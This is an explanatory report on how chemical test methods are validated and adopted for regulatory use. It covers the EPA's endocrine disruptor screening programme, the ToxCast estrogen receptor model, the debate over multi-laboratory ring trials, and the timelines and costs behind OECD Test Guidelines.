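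Staff blamed the EPA's leaders, and some told the Inspector General that their superiors had instructed them to act as if the programme had no funding, although Congress was still paying for it. In fiscal year 2021 the programme had $7.5 million, enough to support at least seven full-time staff, but had only about four. The agency later said that its staff had received minimal support from the first Trump administration, which repeatedly proposed to eliminate the programme's budget. This explains much of the delay from 2017 to 2021, but not why the EPA had issued no orders for the second list before then.

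Part of the reason may be that the EPA had lost interest in its own tests. In 2012 it began moving towards automated cell tests and computer models, which were expected to be cheaper and faster and to use fewer animals. By the time it had validated 11 tests and used them on 52 chemicals, it was already working on replacements. The 2011 audit had urged the agency to keep using the validated tests until the new ones were ready. That would have been slow and expensive, but it would have produced data on the second list.

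The 2021 audit cites an estimate that endocrine-disrupting pesticides cost the United States $42 billion a year. If that is roughly right, years of delay were very costly. But earlier validation would have prevented some of the harm only if the EPA had acted on the results, and according to Maffini and Vandenberg, the first round of tests led to no regulatory action.

### The new plan and the second settlement

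The EPA agreed to all ten recommendations in the 2021 audit and promised to complete them by set deadlines, the last in September 2025. In December 2022, before most of those deadlines, farmworker and environmental groups sued the agency, again accusing it of failing to carry out the 1996 mandate (Alianza Nacional de Campesinas, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2022).

In October 2023 the EPA published a plan that reversed much of the earlier expansion. It put human health and the active ingredients of conventional pesticides first, and left wildlife effects, inert ingredients, and biological and antimicrobial pesticides for later. The agency also decided to collect hormone data through the registration review that each pesticide already goes through every 15 years, instead of through a separate programme.

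For many decisions, the EPA now plans to rely on data it already has. Companies routinely submit animal studies of reproduction when they register a pesticide, and the agency considers some of these sufficient to assess effects on estrogen and androgens. The 1996 law allowed this, since Congress had asked for "other scientifically relevant information" as well as validated tests. According to PETA, the White House budget office pressed the EPA in 2009 to accept existing data wherever it could. The agency could perhaps have assessed some pesticides this way in the early 2000s, without waiting for the first tier, but the older studies might not have been good enough, and the EPA had less experience in judging hormonal effects from them.

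The 2009 tests are still in use. The EPA identified 30 pesticide reviews as its first priority and planned to request specified first-tier data for them. Companies can now use validated computer models in place of four of the 11 tests. Between September and November 2024, the agency sent formal data requests for 24 of the priority chemicals, according to EPA (2025). As in 2009, companies may submit new data or cite existing data, and they may also ask for a waiver. The Environmental Protection Network warned that the agency had tracked companies' replies poorly in the past. The EPA has since set up a website that shows the status of each request.

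The parties finalised their settlement on 12 December 2024. Center for Food Safety's *Victory! EPA Ends Decades of Inaction on Assessing Endocrine-Disrupting Harms of Pesticides* (2024), by one of the plaintiffs, describes the terms as proposed two months earlier. The EPA would collect data and assess endocrine effects over five years, and finish assessing 86 pesticides within ten years, by about the end of 2034, 38 years after the Act. The 86 are less than 7% of the pesticides registered in 2020, although the agency says it already has enough estrogen and androgen data on some of the others. The EPA's *Proposed Partial Settlement Agreement and Consent Decree* (2024) put some of the commitments in a consent decree, which, as a court order, should be easier to enforce than the "best efforts" of 2001.

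In September 2026 the EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP)* page still described the programme as "rebuilding". Thyroid effects remain the hardest to test without animals. Pereira, a researcher at the EPA, explained in a February 2026 talk, *Predictivity Assessment of the Human Thyroid Microtissue Assay*, that the existing non-animal tests show whether a chemical interacts with a particular molecule in the thyroid system, but not whether the thyroid then makes more or less hormone. Pereira was studying how well a test on human thyroid tissue could fill that gap.

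## An estrogen receptor model accepted by another route, and the dispute over multi-laboratory trials

In June 2015 the EPA announced that it planned to accept a computer model's results in place of three of its 11 first-tier endocrine tests. The model combines 18 of the automated tests that the agency had been turning to since 2012. The EPA judged the model by its results on reference chemicals instead of organising a ring trial. Toxicologists still disagree about how often other new methods should be accepted without one.

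### Eighteen tests and one score

The data came from ToxCast, an EPA programme that uses robots to expose cells or proteins to large numbers of chemicals. Estrogen works through a chain of events. It attaches to a receptor, two receptors pair up, and the pair attaches to DNA. The cell then makes RNA and protein from certain genes, and may start to divide. Browne, Judson and colleagues (2015), in *Screening Chemicals for Estrogen Receptor Bioactivity Using a Computational Model*, describe tests at each step:

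| What the test detects | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| The chemical attaches to the receptor (human, mouse or cow) | 3 |
| Two receptors pair up | 6 |
| The pair attaches to DNA | 2 |
| The cell makes RNA | 2 |
| The cell makes protein | 2 |
| Cells multiply | 1 |
| The chemical blocks estrogen's effect | 2 |

Any one of these tests can give a false result. A chemical that glows will brighten the wells in a test that measures light, even if it doesn't bind to the receptor, and dying cells can also produce false signals. But glowing shouldn't affect the binding tests, which use a radioactive label, or the growth test, which takes an electrical measurement. A real estrogen should produce a signal in most of the tests, whatever technology they use.

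The model looks for these patterns. At each concentration, it finds the mix of explanations that best accounts for the 18 readings. In outline, it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{18}\Big(x_i-\sum_j F_{ij}R_j\Big)^2$$

where $x_i$ is the reading from test $i$ and $R_j$ is the strength of explanation $j$, within set limits. $F_{ij}$ is 1 if that explanation would affect the test and 0 if it wouldn't. *Uncertainty quantification in ToxCast high throughput screening* counts 26 explanations, including estrogen-like activity, blocking of the receptor, and interference with particular technologies.

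The computer repeats the calculation at 14 concentrations, from 0.01 to 100 micromolar. The chemical's score is the rescaled area under the curve for estrogen-like activity. A score of 0 means no activity, and the contraceptive drug ethinylestradiol scores 1. Bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics, scores 0.45.

A score of 0.1 or more counts as positive. A score of 0.1 corresponds to a chemical that needs a concentration of about 100 micromolar, the highest in the model, to produce half its maximum effect. Scores between 0 and 0.1 are inconclusive, usually because only one or two tests responded, and only at the highest concentrations.

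The model counts all 18 tests equally. Browne and colleagues tried giving the more reliable ones more weight, but the scores hardly changed, and the weights would have added 18 numbers that were hard to justify. Leaving the weights out also gave the developers fewer ways to fit the model to the reference chemicals.

### How well the scores matched

Browne and colleagues compared the scores with two reference standards. The first was a list of 40 chemicals that had given reproducible results in older laboratory tests. The second was the uterotrophic test, in which a technician doses young rodents, or rodents without ovaries, for a few days and weighs the uterus. Reviewers went through more than 1,000 articles and picked out 442 uterotrophic studies, covering 103 chemicals, that were close enough to the official method. Browne and colleagues also compared the scores with results that companies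 had submitted under the EPA's 2009 test orders.

| Reference standard | Agreement if any score above 0 is positive | Agreement without inconclusive scores |
|---|---|---|
| Older laboratory tests | 37 of 40 (93%) | 36 of 38 (95%) |
| Uterotrophic test, chemicals with two or more consistent studies | 37 of 43 (86%) | 37 of 39 (95%) |
| Uterotrophic test, all chemicals | 86 of 103 (83%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
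| EPA first-tier results | 41 of 49 (84%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |

The 100% in the last row means very little. None of the 49 chemicals was clearly positive in the first-tier estrogen tests, so a model that classified every chemical as inactive would also have scored 100%. The first row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because its reference chemicals were chosen using results from tests much like the ones in the model. *A Curated Database of Rodent Uterotrophic Bioactivity* calls this way of choosing them circular.

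The animal results are better evidence, but the 95% depends on which chemicals are included. Results for some of the 43 "consistent" chemicals were also mixed. A chemical counted as active if at least two studies were positive, even if others were negative. Nonylphenol, for example, qualified with five positive studies and four negative ones.

The other 60 of the 103 chemicals had a single study or conflicting results. The model agreed with the animal result for 38 (83%) of the 46 that had a clear score, but it identified only 9 of the 14 positives. Some of those misses may be due to errors in the rodent tests. Of the chemicals with more than one study, 26% had at least one positive and one negative result. Among studies that injected young rats with bisphenol A, one found an effect at 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and another found none at 1,000. As with the rabbit eye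 test, nobody can say how many of the disagreements are due to errors in the new method.

The model's measured accuracy also depends on how one counts inconclusive scores. Of the 55 chemicals that increased uterine weight in at least one study, the model clearly identified 38 (69%), with scores of 0.1 or more. Another 11 were inconclusive, and six (11%) scored 0. Browne and colleagues say that inconclusive chemicals would get further testing, so the worrying errors are the six that scored 0.

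The cut-off also strongly affects how many chemicals look like estrogens. Of the 1,812 chemicals with full data, 133 (7%) were positive and 276 (15%) inconclusive. Lowering the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.01 would add 139 positives, more than doubling the total. Raising it slightly would lose three of the 25 active chemicals that the model clearly identified on the first list, because their published scores are exactly 0.1. Tying the cut-off to the highest concentration in the model was a reasonable way to avoid picking the one that gave the best accuracy.

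The model still had more evidence behind it than the tests it was meant to replace. The original validation studies used 12 chemicals for the receptor activation test, 23 for the binding test and seven for the uterotrophic test. The multi-laboratory study and review of the binding test took the EPA more than six years, and 35% of the reference chemicals gave results that differed between laboratories or from what toxicologists expected.

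### What the EPA accepted

The EPA's outside scientific advisers reviewed the model in December 2014. According to the agency's notice in the Federal Register (2015), the advisers fully endorsed it as a replacement for the binding and activation tests but couldn't agree about the uterotrophic test, which uses animals. Browne and colleagues, three of whom worked for the EPA, wrote their paper partly in response. They concluded that the animal test would add no information for a chemical that already had a score from the model. A week after the paper came out, the EPA announced that it planned to accept the model in place of all three tests. The agency's reasoning on the uterotrophic test was good, but the independent review had not settled whether the model could replace it.

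Under the plan, a company that received a test order could cite an existing score, pay for new data from the 18 tests, or run the three older tests. The notice was not binding on the EPA or anyone else. It treated existing scores as "other scientifically relevant information", the phrase Congress had used in 1996 alongside its requirement for validated tests. In 2009 the EPA had not accepted ToxCast results as such information, because it hadn't yet confirmed that they were reliable and relevant.

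A positive score from the model means only that a chemical may act on the estrogen receptor. The EPA warns against reading it as proof of endocrine disruption, which would require harm in a living animal. Like many cell tests, the 18 tests have limited ability to detect chemicals that become active only after the body has processed them. They also work less well for chemicals that evaporate or don't dissolve. One of the six chemicals that scored zero was a volatile silicone compound that had raised uterine weight in three studies, and some of it may have evaporated before it reached the cells. Browne and colleagues assessed only how well the model identifies chemicals that imitate estrogen, not those that block it, and didn't propose to replace the longer rat tests.

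The lack of a ring trial matters when a company pays for new data, because the regulator needs to know that the laboratories the company hires would get the same results. Agreement among the model's 18 tests doesn't establish that. One of the 18 measures the growth of human breast cancer cells, as did the failed MCF-7 test, which had looked excellent when its developer ran it. A similar failure shouldn't change the model's score much, since it would affect only one test of 18. If the company cites an existing score instead, no other laboratory has to repeat anything, because everyone is using the same measurements.

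Researchers have since tried using fewer tests. The best small set has four, one each for binding, pairing, gene activation and cell growth. According to *Chemistry domain of applicability evaluation*, its developers chose it because it had the highest minimum balanced accuracy with the fewest tests, meaning that its worst result was better than the worst results of the other sets. An editorial, *Next generation chemical risk assessment*, reports that it works consistently across chemicals with diverse structures. Four tests would be cheaper and much easier to transfer to a new laboratory. But a smaller set gives less protection if one test goes wrong, which strengthens the case for checking each test in a second laboratory.

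Other regulators can use the scores as evidence, and the EU's *Guidance for the identification of endocrine disruptors* includes the model in its testing strategy. But the EPA's decision gave the model no status under Mutual Acceptance of Data, so no other country had to accept its results.

### The case against requiring ring trials

Browne and colleagues wrote that validating even a simple test in several laboratories takes 7 to 10 years. They saw no practical alternative to faster methods validated on large sets of reference chemicals, because the EPA had about 10,000 chemicals to screen.

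Three of them, Patience Browne, Warren Casey and Nicole Kleinstreuer, later helped to write *A framework for establishing scientific confidence in new approach methodologies*, with colleagues from the EPA, the European Commission and an animal-protection group, among others. Casey had also helped to manage the MCF-7 study, so he had seen at first hand what a ring trial could expose. The framework has five elements:

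- The method is fit for a stated purpose, with an acceptable level of uncertainty.
- It reflects human biology, which matters more than agreement with an animal test.
- Its developers have characterised it technically, including its accuracy, reproducibility and limits.
- The data are sound and, as far as possible, public.
- Independent experts have reviewed it to a degree that suits its use.

The framework takes a more moderate position on ring trials than some summaries of the debate suggest. It says an exhaustive comparison between laboratories "may not always be necessary". Reproducibility within one laboratory may be enough for some methods, especially those that only one laboratory will use. A method that several laboratories will use should still go through a small transfer study in a second laboratory. A strong set of reference chemicals may then be more useful than a long and costly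 trial.

The framework also argues that a ring trial may measure the quality of the laboratories rather than of the method. This is a fair criticism of a trial with one badly trained participant, but it is weaker against trials in general, because under Mutual Acceptance of Data regulators need to know how a method performs in ordinary competent laboratories.

ICCVAM published its own framework, *Validation, Qualification, and Regulatory Acceptance of New Approach Methodologies*, in March 2024. Ryman and Becker (2025) say in *Reproduction of the human relevant potency threshold (HRPT)* that the 2022 framework strongly influenced it. Its six elements are nearly the same: context of use, biological relevance, technical characterisation, data integrity, transparency and independent review. In Ryman and Becker's outline of the ICCVAM framework, reproducibility is still part of the assessment,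 as one of eight items that a developer should document, but ring trials have no heading of their own.

Ryman and Becker, of the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, favour this kind of framework but complain that nobody has properly defined "fit-for-purpose validation" or said how to carry it out. This is a serious problem for decision-makers, because a developer can nearly always argue that a method is fit for some purpose, whereas a ring trial with a target of 80% agreement can fail.

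One can also make a good case for a method's biological relevance without learning whether laboratories can reproduce its results. *Establishing scientific confidence*, a 2026 review, uses the new frameworks to assess how closely a lab-grown model of the human airway resembles the real one. It leaves evaluating particular test methods to others, since that would require a close look at each protocol.

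### The case for keeping them

Defenders of ring trials agree that validation takes too long, but they don't think the laboratory work usually causes the delay. They cite a test on fish gill cells. Its experiments took less than two years and ended in 2016, but the OECD didn't adopt the test until 2021. They also cite KeratinoSens, a skin allergy test whose ring trial took less than a year. These examples favour their case, unlike the EPA's estrogen binding test, but they do show that the figure of 7 to 10 years can't describe ring trials alone. It is closer to the time a method needs to go from early development to an adopted guideline.

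Their main argument is that trials reveal faults that nobody thought to look for, like the plasticware and unstable cells that have disrupted past studies. Once the coded-sample phase starts, the laboratories can no longer adjust the protocol, so any step that the developer forgot to write down shows up as a disagreement between laboratories. In a survey *Nature* published in 2016, more than 70% of over 1,500 scientists said they had tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment. Most of them weren't running standardised safety tests, but new test methods often come out of the same kind of research laboratory.

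The defenders also worry about international trust. Regulators now accept a study done under a Test Guideline without re-examining the protocol, because they know other laboratories have already tried it. If some guidelines lacked that evidence, countries might again ask for their own studies, some of them on animals. A company could also challenge a ban or restriction in court by attacking the reliability of the test behind it. Their argument applies mainly to methods proposed for OECD adoption. It is much weaker against a single agency that uses one set of measurements, as the EPA does when a company cites an existing ToxCast score.

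The defenders also want to change how trials were run in the 1990s. They would first decide whether a method is biologically relevant, then run a trial that only has to show reliability. They would also compare measurements instead of yes-or-no answers, which makes each chemical more informative. In the fish gill trial, five laboratories tested six chemicals three times each, for a total of 90 runs, compared with 540 in the EPISKIN corrosion trial. Measurements remain useful if regulators later change the cut-off, because statisticians can work out how often laboratories would disagree at the new cut-off.

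### How far apart the two sides are

For a method that many laboratories will use, both sides want a clear protocol, reproducible results in the developer's laboratory, and a transfer to an independent laboratory that tests coded chemicals. Both also accept that animal data are an imperfect reference standard. They mainly disagree about whether one outside laboratory and a few chemicals are enough.

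The MCF-7 results give a rough idea of what such a small study can catch. In the antagonist test, CertiChem and Hiyoshi agreed on 17 of 26 chemicals. If Hiyoshi had tested only six of the 26, chosen at random, the chance of seeing no disagreement would have been

$$\frac{\binom{17}{6}}{\binom{26}{6}}=\frac{12{,}376}{230{,}230}\approx 0.05$$

A single disagreement wouldn't prove much, because good tests produce them too. If the managers had agreed to stop and investigate after two or more disagreements, the chance of an investigation would have been about 70%, compared with about 11% for a test on which laboratories truly agree 90% of the time. Six chemicals and one extra laboratory would therefore probably have exposed the problem.

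The same study would be poor at detecting a moderate fault. If the true rate of agreement were 80%, there would be about a 66% chance of fewer than two disagreements, in which case the test would be accepted. When two laboratories disagree, their results also don't show which one is unusual. The third laboratory in the MCF-7 trial helped with this.

A sensible compromise is to start with the small study and add laboratories or chemicals if the result is unclear, or if moderate disagreement would have serious consequences in the method's intended use. The first stage could be enough for a screening test whose results will be checked later, but probably not for a method whose results alone will determine whether a chemical may be sold in 38 countries.

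### Rewriting GD 34

The OECD's national co-ordinators held a workshop in December 2022 on what new technology meant for validation, and took on the revision of GD 34 in 2023. The OECD's *Report on the WNT Workshop how to prepare the Test Guidelines Programme* (2023) records that they were using "readiness" to mean that a method was ready for validation, for drafting as a guideline, or for use by regulators. Each stage requires more evidence than the one before. In early feedback, countries said that methods that are hard to transfer generally shouldn't become guidelines, because too few laboratories could run them.

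In January 2023 the co-ordinators also called for "urgent mobilisation" of money to show that methods developed in single laboratories are reproducible, according to NICEATM's *ICCVAM Contributions to OECD Activities*. They evidently wanted more testing in other laboratories and thought a shortage of funds for it was holding methods back.

Harrill, one of the leaders of the revision, has described the draft readiness templates. A developer has to explain what regulators would use the method for, identify the critical steps and main sources of variation, and show that results hold up over time in the developer's own laboratory. As evidence from a second laboratory builds up, the developer adds any changes to the protocol, the reasons for any disagreement, and how the developer's conflict of interest was handled. An independent party may also audit the data. The templates don't have to produce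 a score, and validation bodies can adapt them. This flexibility makes them useful for spotting gaps, but two bodies could reach different decisions from the same form.

For computer models, the draft criteria include:

- a description of the algorithm that is detailed enough for outsiders to evaluate it, with evidence that the code works as intended
- quality-controlled inputs and outputs, including the data used to train the model
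- a record of the software version and the other software it depends on
- access for independent reviewers, who can run the model themselves
- an assessment of the risk of incorrect predictions

A conventional ring trial makes little sense for a program that gives the same answer on every computer. It is more useful to check whether somebody else can install and run the program correctly, and whether it works on chemicals that its developers didn't use to build it.

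Defined approaches raise a similar question, because they combine laboratory tests with a fixed rule. Kovatch suggested that a simple decision tree might need only expert review, but that a rule relying on complicated code or machine learning might also need a trial by other users. The co-ordinators have to decide whether to validate the component tests separately or together. At the 2022 workshop, most of those who gave early feedback thought each component should be biologically relevant and reproducible, but they disagreed about how accurately it needed to predict animal results.

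The biggest change may be to the trials. Harrill's 2025 outline replaces the separate comparisons in prevalidation and the main trial with one transfer study, between two or more laboratories, and one independent review. Kovatch listed as a priority the question of whether a trial with at least three laboratories and many chemicals was always necessary. If the final text follows Harrill's outline, it will be close to the 2022 framework on this point. That wouldn't be surprising, since Casey, Kleinstreuer and João Barroso, who co-wrote that framework, were among the revision's original leaders.

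The drafting group is broader than its leadership, though. According to ESTIV, it includes regulators, contract laboratories, industry, statisticians and animal-welfare organisations. The group met in person in December 2025 and, according to NICEATM, expects to submit the text for approval in the 2027 review cycle. Countries that want to keep larger trials can object then.

### Pressure from the European Commission

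The Commission's June 2026 roadmap for phasing out animal testing adds political pressure to finish the revision. Čavoški and colleagues report that one of its main commitments on validation is to make the process more efficient by leading the work on GD 34, though the Commission shares that lead with the United States and the Netherlands. The roadmap also commits the Commission to adopt or propose legislation by 2029 for its short-term goals, which include replacing animals in tests for skin allergy, malformations and harm to the developing brain.

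Under the roadmap, new methods must protect people as well as current ones do, but there are no dates for ending animal tests. Čavoški and colleagues accept that scientific progress is hard to schedule, but argue that without dates nobody can hold the Commission to account. The Commission's measures of progress include the number of Test Guidelines proposed to the OECD. This is easy to count, but it rewards proposals even when the methods aren't ready, and unready methods are one of the main reasons validation studies have problems.

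Čavoški and colleagues would prefer the EU to rely less on the OECD. EU law already lets the Commission recognise test methods itself, and the EU has its own network of validation laboratories. They suggest that regulators could reasonably act when several methods support the same conclusion about a chemical, which is close to the reasoning behind the ToxCast model. This would probably be faster than waiting for 38 countries to agree. But companies that sell elsewhere might still have to run the animal test for other regulators, because Mutual Acceptance of Data wouldn't cover the new method's results.

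## Where the time and money went across the cases

Critics of ring trials say that validating even a simple test takes 7 to 10 years, while defenders cite trials that took less than two. Both figures can be right, because the two sides use different start and end points.

The table below gives the main dates for the earlier cases and adds three methods. The fish gill cell test uses gill cells in place of live fish, and *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology* (Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) gives its dates. The dates for the other two methods, LLNA: DA and the comet assay, come from Kojima's history of Japanese work. LLNA: DA is a variant of the mouse lymph node test that measures ATP, a molecule that cells use for energy, instead of radioactivity. The comet assay looks for DNA damage in live animals.

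| Method | First published | Trial begun | Trial ended | Review completed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin corrosion | 1996 (EpiDerm only) | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | TG 431, 2004 |
| Skin irritation | 2005 (improved version) | November 2003 | June 2006 | April 2007 | TG 439, July 2010 |
| Cow-cornea eye test | Missing | Missing | By 1995 | 2006 | TG 437, September 2009 |
| Mouse lymph node test (LLNA) | Missing | By 1991 | 1998 | February 1999 | TG 429, 2002 |
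| KeratinoSens | Missing | Mid-2009 | Early 2010 | Missing | TG 442D, 2015 |
| Two-out-of-three rule | Missing | No trial; project began December 2017 | No trial | Missing | Guideline 497, June 2021 |
| Duckweed test | Missing | 1998 | 1999 | No formal review | Text agreed after October 2003; adoption date missing |
| MCF-7 test | Missing | Missing | 2011 | Missing | Stopped, 2011 |
| Embryonic stem cell test | Missing | Missing | About 2000 | Missing | No guideline |
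| EPA estrogen binding test | Missing | August 2002 | Missing | April 2009 | In use in the US, October 2009 |
| EPA estrogen receptor model | June 2015 | No trial | No trial | December 2014 | EPA plan to accept it, June 2015 |
| Fish gill cell test | Missing | 2015 | 2016 | Missing | TG 249, 2021 |
| LLNA: DA | Missing | Missing | By 2008 | Missing | TG 442A, 2010 |
| Comet assay | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | TG 489, 2014 or 2016 |

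Kojima gives both years for the comet assay. For LLNA: DA, the only evidence of when the trial ended is the publication date of the article that reported it. Publication dates are a poor guide, since the OECD adopted a related test, LLNA: BrdU-ELISA, a year before the article on that test's trial came out.

### The intervals

Most of the dates are precise only to the year, so an interval in whole years could be off by almost a year in either direction.

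| Method | Trial | End of trial to review | Review to adoption | End of trial to adoption | Start of trial to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin corrosion | 1 year | 1 year | 6 years | 7 years | 8 years |
| Skin irritation | 2 years 7 months | 10 months | 3 years 3 months | 4 years 1 month | 6 years 8 months |
| Cow-cornea eye test | Missing | 11 years | 3 years | 14 years | Missing |
| LLNA | 7 years of separate studies | 1 year | 3 years | 4 years | 11 years |
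| KeratinoSens | Under 1 year | Missing | Missing | 5 years | 6 years |
| Fish gill cell test | Under 2 years | Missing | Missing | 5 years | 6 years |
| Duckweed test (to agreed text) | 1 year | No formal review | No formal review | 4 years | 5 years |
| EPA estrogen binding test (to use in the US) | Missing | Missing | 6 months | Missing | 7 years 2 months |
| LLNA: DA | Missing | Missing | Missing | About 2 years, from publication | Missing |

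Trial start, trial end and adoption dates are all available for four of the cell-based methods: skin corrosion, skin irritation, KeratinoSens and the fish gill test. Their trials took roughly an eighth to two-fifths of the time from the start of the trial to the adoption of the guideline, and at least four more years passed after each trial ended. Skipping the trials would have saved 1 to 2.5 years, but most of the wait would have remained. It might have saved slightly more, because some of the later argument was about the trials. In the skin corrosion case, for example, countries objected to a draft that required the exact set-up used in the validation study.

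The EPA's estrogen binding test took nearly seven years to get through its multi-laboratory study and review, and then only six months to come into use. The EPA was acting alone, so it didn't need other countries to agree. Multi-laboratory studies can therefore be the slowest step, particularly if the test isn't working properly when the study starts.

LLNA: DA, which was based on a test regulators already accepted, went from a published trial to a guideline in about two years, less than half the time KeratinoSens or the fish gill test took after their trials. The kinetic DPRA, also based on an accepted test, took about three years for its trial and adoption together. Both fit the idea that regulators move faster on variants of tests they already accept, but two methods are too few to establish it.

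### Which clock gives a decade

*Scientific concepts and methods for moving persistence assessments into the 21st century* says that it often takes more than 10 years from when somebody identifies the need for a test to when the OECD publishes a guideline for it.

The cases support the figure of a decade if it is counted from the first work in several laboratories. Skin corrosion and skin irritation each took about 11 years from prevalidation to the guideline, and the LLNA took about 11 years from its first published interlaboratory study. These periods cover more than the ring trial, so a decade overstates the length of the trial itself, by a factor of about four for skin irritation.

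According to the same article, adoption takes at least two years even if no more validation is needed. The OECD's calendar accounts for most of this time. If every decision waits for the annual meeting of the national co-ordinators, a country that submits a proposal by the mid-November deadline gets an answer in April. If the experts then finish the text within a year, the co-ordinators can approve it the following April, and the OECD publishes it in June or July. That takes 19 or 20 months without setbacks. Because a trial can end at any time of year, waiting for the November deadline adds six months on average. A text that isn't ready for its April meeting is delayed by another year.

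The OECD adopted the cow-cornea test in 2009, three years after ICCVAM evaluated it. The up-and-down procedure for acute poisoning took two years. According to NICEATM, ICCVAM recommended it in 2001 and the OECD adopted it in 2003. Yet The Rose Sheet's *Global animal testing alternatives* reports that the OECD's 2009 adoption of the cow-cornea and chicken-eye tests was its "fastest ever", because of ICCVAM's thorough evaluation and the involvement of validation bodies in Europe and Japan. That record must refer to some shorter part of the process.

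### Why these cases may not be typical

Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of how long test methods take to go from trial to adoption, and the well-known cases may be unusual. In an article defending ring trials, Jacobs and colleagues chose the fish gill test, KeratinoSens and the kinetic DPRA as examples of rapid validation, while MCF-7 is well known because it was an expensive failure.

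Looking only at adopted methods also makes the process seem faster than it is. Kojima lists six validated methods that the OECD has yet to accept, including a newer embryonic stem cell test, and leaving them out makes the average time too low. The Bhas 42 test, which looks for chemicals that make cells behave like cancer cells, went through an international validation study, but the results weren't good enough for a Test Guideline. The OECD published the method as a guidance document instead, so it is hard to say when its process should count as finished.

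A better study would not need much new research. OECD's *work plan test guidelines 2024* (2024) lists when each project joined the programme. Comparing those dates with adoption dates would show how long the OECD stage usually takes and how many projects never finish. Finding out when the laboratories started and stopped work would be harder, as the gaps in the table suggest.

### What a validation study costs

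In 2023 the OECD asked people who work on validation what it costs, who pays and what causes delays. *OECD Stakeholders' Survey and Workshop on Operational and Financial Aspects of Validation* (Gourmelon, 2023) reports 121 responses and a total cost of about 200,000 to 500,000 euros per method, depending on the method's complexity. The main costs were training other laboratories, testing whether their results agreed, and buying, coding and shipping the chemicals.

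The OECD says that range covers laboratory expenses but not staff. This is a little puzzling, because the survey's list of costs includes training, statistical analysis and report writing, which are mostly staff time. Staff could easily double the bill. If three laboratories each assigned one person half-time for two years, and a manager also worked half-time for that period, the work would take four person-years. At a hypothetical 100,000 euros per person-year, staff would add 400,000 euros.

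Harrill's average of $300,000 to $500,000 may not be independent confirmation, because it comes from a talk that summarised the OECD's discussions with the same community. Harrill didn't say whether it included staff costs. Neither figure clearly covers the years of development before a trial or the experts' time afterwards. The $4 million spent on MCF-7 did include developing the protocol, which is one reason it looks so much larger.

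These sums are small compared with what governments spend on developing new methods. The European Commission spent about 200 million euros on animal-free toxicology projects between 2007 and 2013 (Sanz, Matyjasiak and colleagues, 2025, *Transitional initiatives for advancing the phasing out of the use of animals*). Kojima counts 75 validated methods in the OECD's non-animal guidelines for human health. At 500,000 euros each, the laboratory work to validate all 75 would cost 37.5 million euros, less than a fifth of what the Commission spent. This estimate leaves out staff and all the methods that failed, but even if the total were two or three times as high, validation wouldn't be the expensive part of replacing animal tests.

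### Who pays

The European Commission paid the full cost of early validation projects, including those for skin corrosion, skin irritation and the embryonic stem cell test. Jacobs and colleagues say this made it easier to keep the choice and coding of chemicals independent. Later, public and private sponsors shared the cost of validating the DPRA and h-CLAT. Companies now sponsor more of the studies themselves, which makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. In the United States and Japan, governments have generally paid. In international studies, each partner often finds the money for its own laboratories.

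A company that sells cultured skin has a good reason to pay for validation, because laboratories that follow the guideline may buy its product. There is less incentive to pay for validating a method that anyone can run with ordinary materials. Once the OECD adopts it, every country and company can use it, including those that paid nothing. Most respondents to the OECD's survey thought that all the groups involved should contribute, not just the developer.

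Academics invent many of the methods but have little reason to help validate them. Journals aren't keen to publish the same experiment repeated many times in several laboratories, and the OECD says such work doesn't help a researcher's career. Kojima, who spent years organising Japanese validation studies, writes that some developers worried their published papers and data would become useless if validation changed the protocol.

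Jacobs and colleagues argue that the large European research projects are poorly suited to finishing a validation because they lack the expertise, focus, time and dedicated money. According to the OECD's report on their December 2022 workshop, the national co-ordinators concluded that current research programmes don't pay for validation at all. On 23 January 2023 they publicly asked countries and regions for money to show that methods developed in single laboratories are reproducible.

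The survey came next, followed by a workshop that December. The OECD's *Workshop report on operational and financial aspects of validation* again asked for more public money, this time including the cost of independent peer review. In September 2025, despite the 2023 appeal, Harrill still described funding as difficult to obtain, to budget for and to keep when a study's timetable changes.

### What caused the delays

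Some delay is unavoidable if regulators want evidence from more than one laboratory. The rest depends on how governments, sponsors and laboratories organise the work.

| Cause | Example | Unavoidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unready methods | The first cell line for an estrogen test called ER CALUX failed when other laboratories tried it | Finding the fault takes time; finding it late is avoidable |
| Funding gaps | Nobody had money left to investigate the MCF-7 failure | No |
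| Shipping and staffing | Skin tissue crossing the Atlantic repeatedly arrived at least a day late | Mostly no |
| Weak reference data | Experts had to re-examine old mouse and human results for Guideline 497 | Mostly yes, the first time |
| Peer review | The LLNA review took 13 months | Yes |
| Annual voting | A method can wait up to 17 months after its trial for the OECD to accept the project | No |
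| Patents and single products | Countries disagreed over how generally to describe the skin corrosion test | No |
| Disagreement over purpose | Regulators had no agreed use for a test of one step in skin allergy | Partly |

The first row includes time spent developing the test as well as validating it. Developers published the first ER CALUX cell line in 2002 and a more stable one in 2005, and reported in 2010 that it had transferred successfully. Part of those eight years went to building a test that worked outside one laboratory, which any regulator would have needed. Validation bodies can control how much money they spend before they discover that a test doesn't work elsewhere.

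Organisers can often find problems with a test cheaply. In one study of cell-killing tests, an experienced laboratory got quite different results from the others. At a face-to-face training session, the organisers learned that it had been treating its culture plates to help the cells grow, which made the cells less sensitive to the poison. Two other tests, both for skin allergy, got no further than prevalidation or an earlier stage because of poor reproducibility or low sensitivity, so no sponsor had to pay for a full trial.

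*Readiness of the in vitro alveolar macrophage assay* (Thá, Vennemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, in which three laboratories used rat lung cells to test 12 coded kinds of particle. All three agreed on how to classify seven of them (58%). The method would have failed a formal trial with a target of 80%. The paper concludes that the method transferred successfully, which seems generous, but it also identifies a main source of the variation, the calf serum in which the cells grow. The developers can now address this before anyone organises a formal validation.

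Planning makes shipping and staffing problems less damaging, though it will never eliminate them. When the skin tissue arrived late, the laboratories tested it anyway because they had no instructions against it, and the late deliveries coincided with invalid runs and inconsistent results. Harrill says some regions now keep studies local to avoid sending samples across borders. That saves time, but a local study wouldn't reveal faults that appear only with another region's supplies. Data handling can also cause problems. In a Japanese study of eye tests with more than 50 participating institutions, the data sheets were incomplete and the statistical analysis took over a year.

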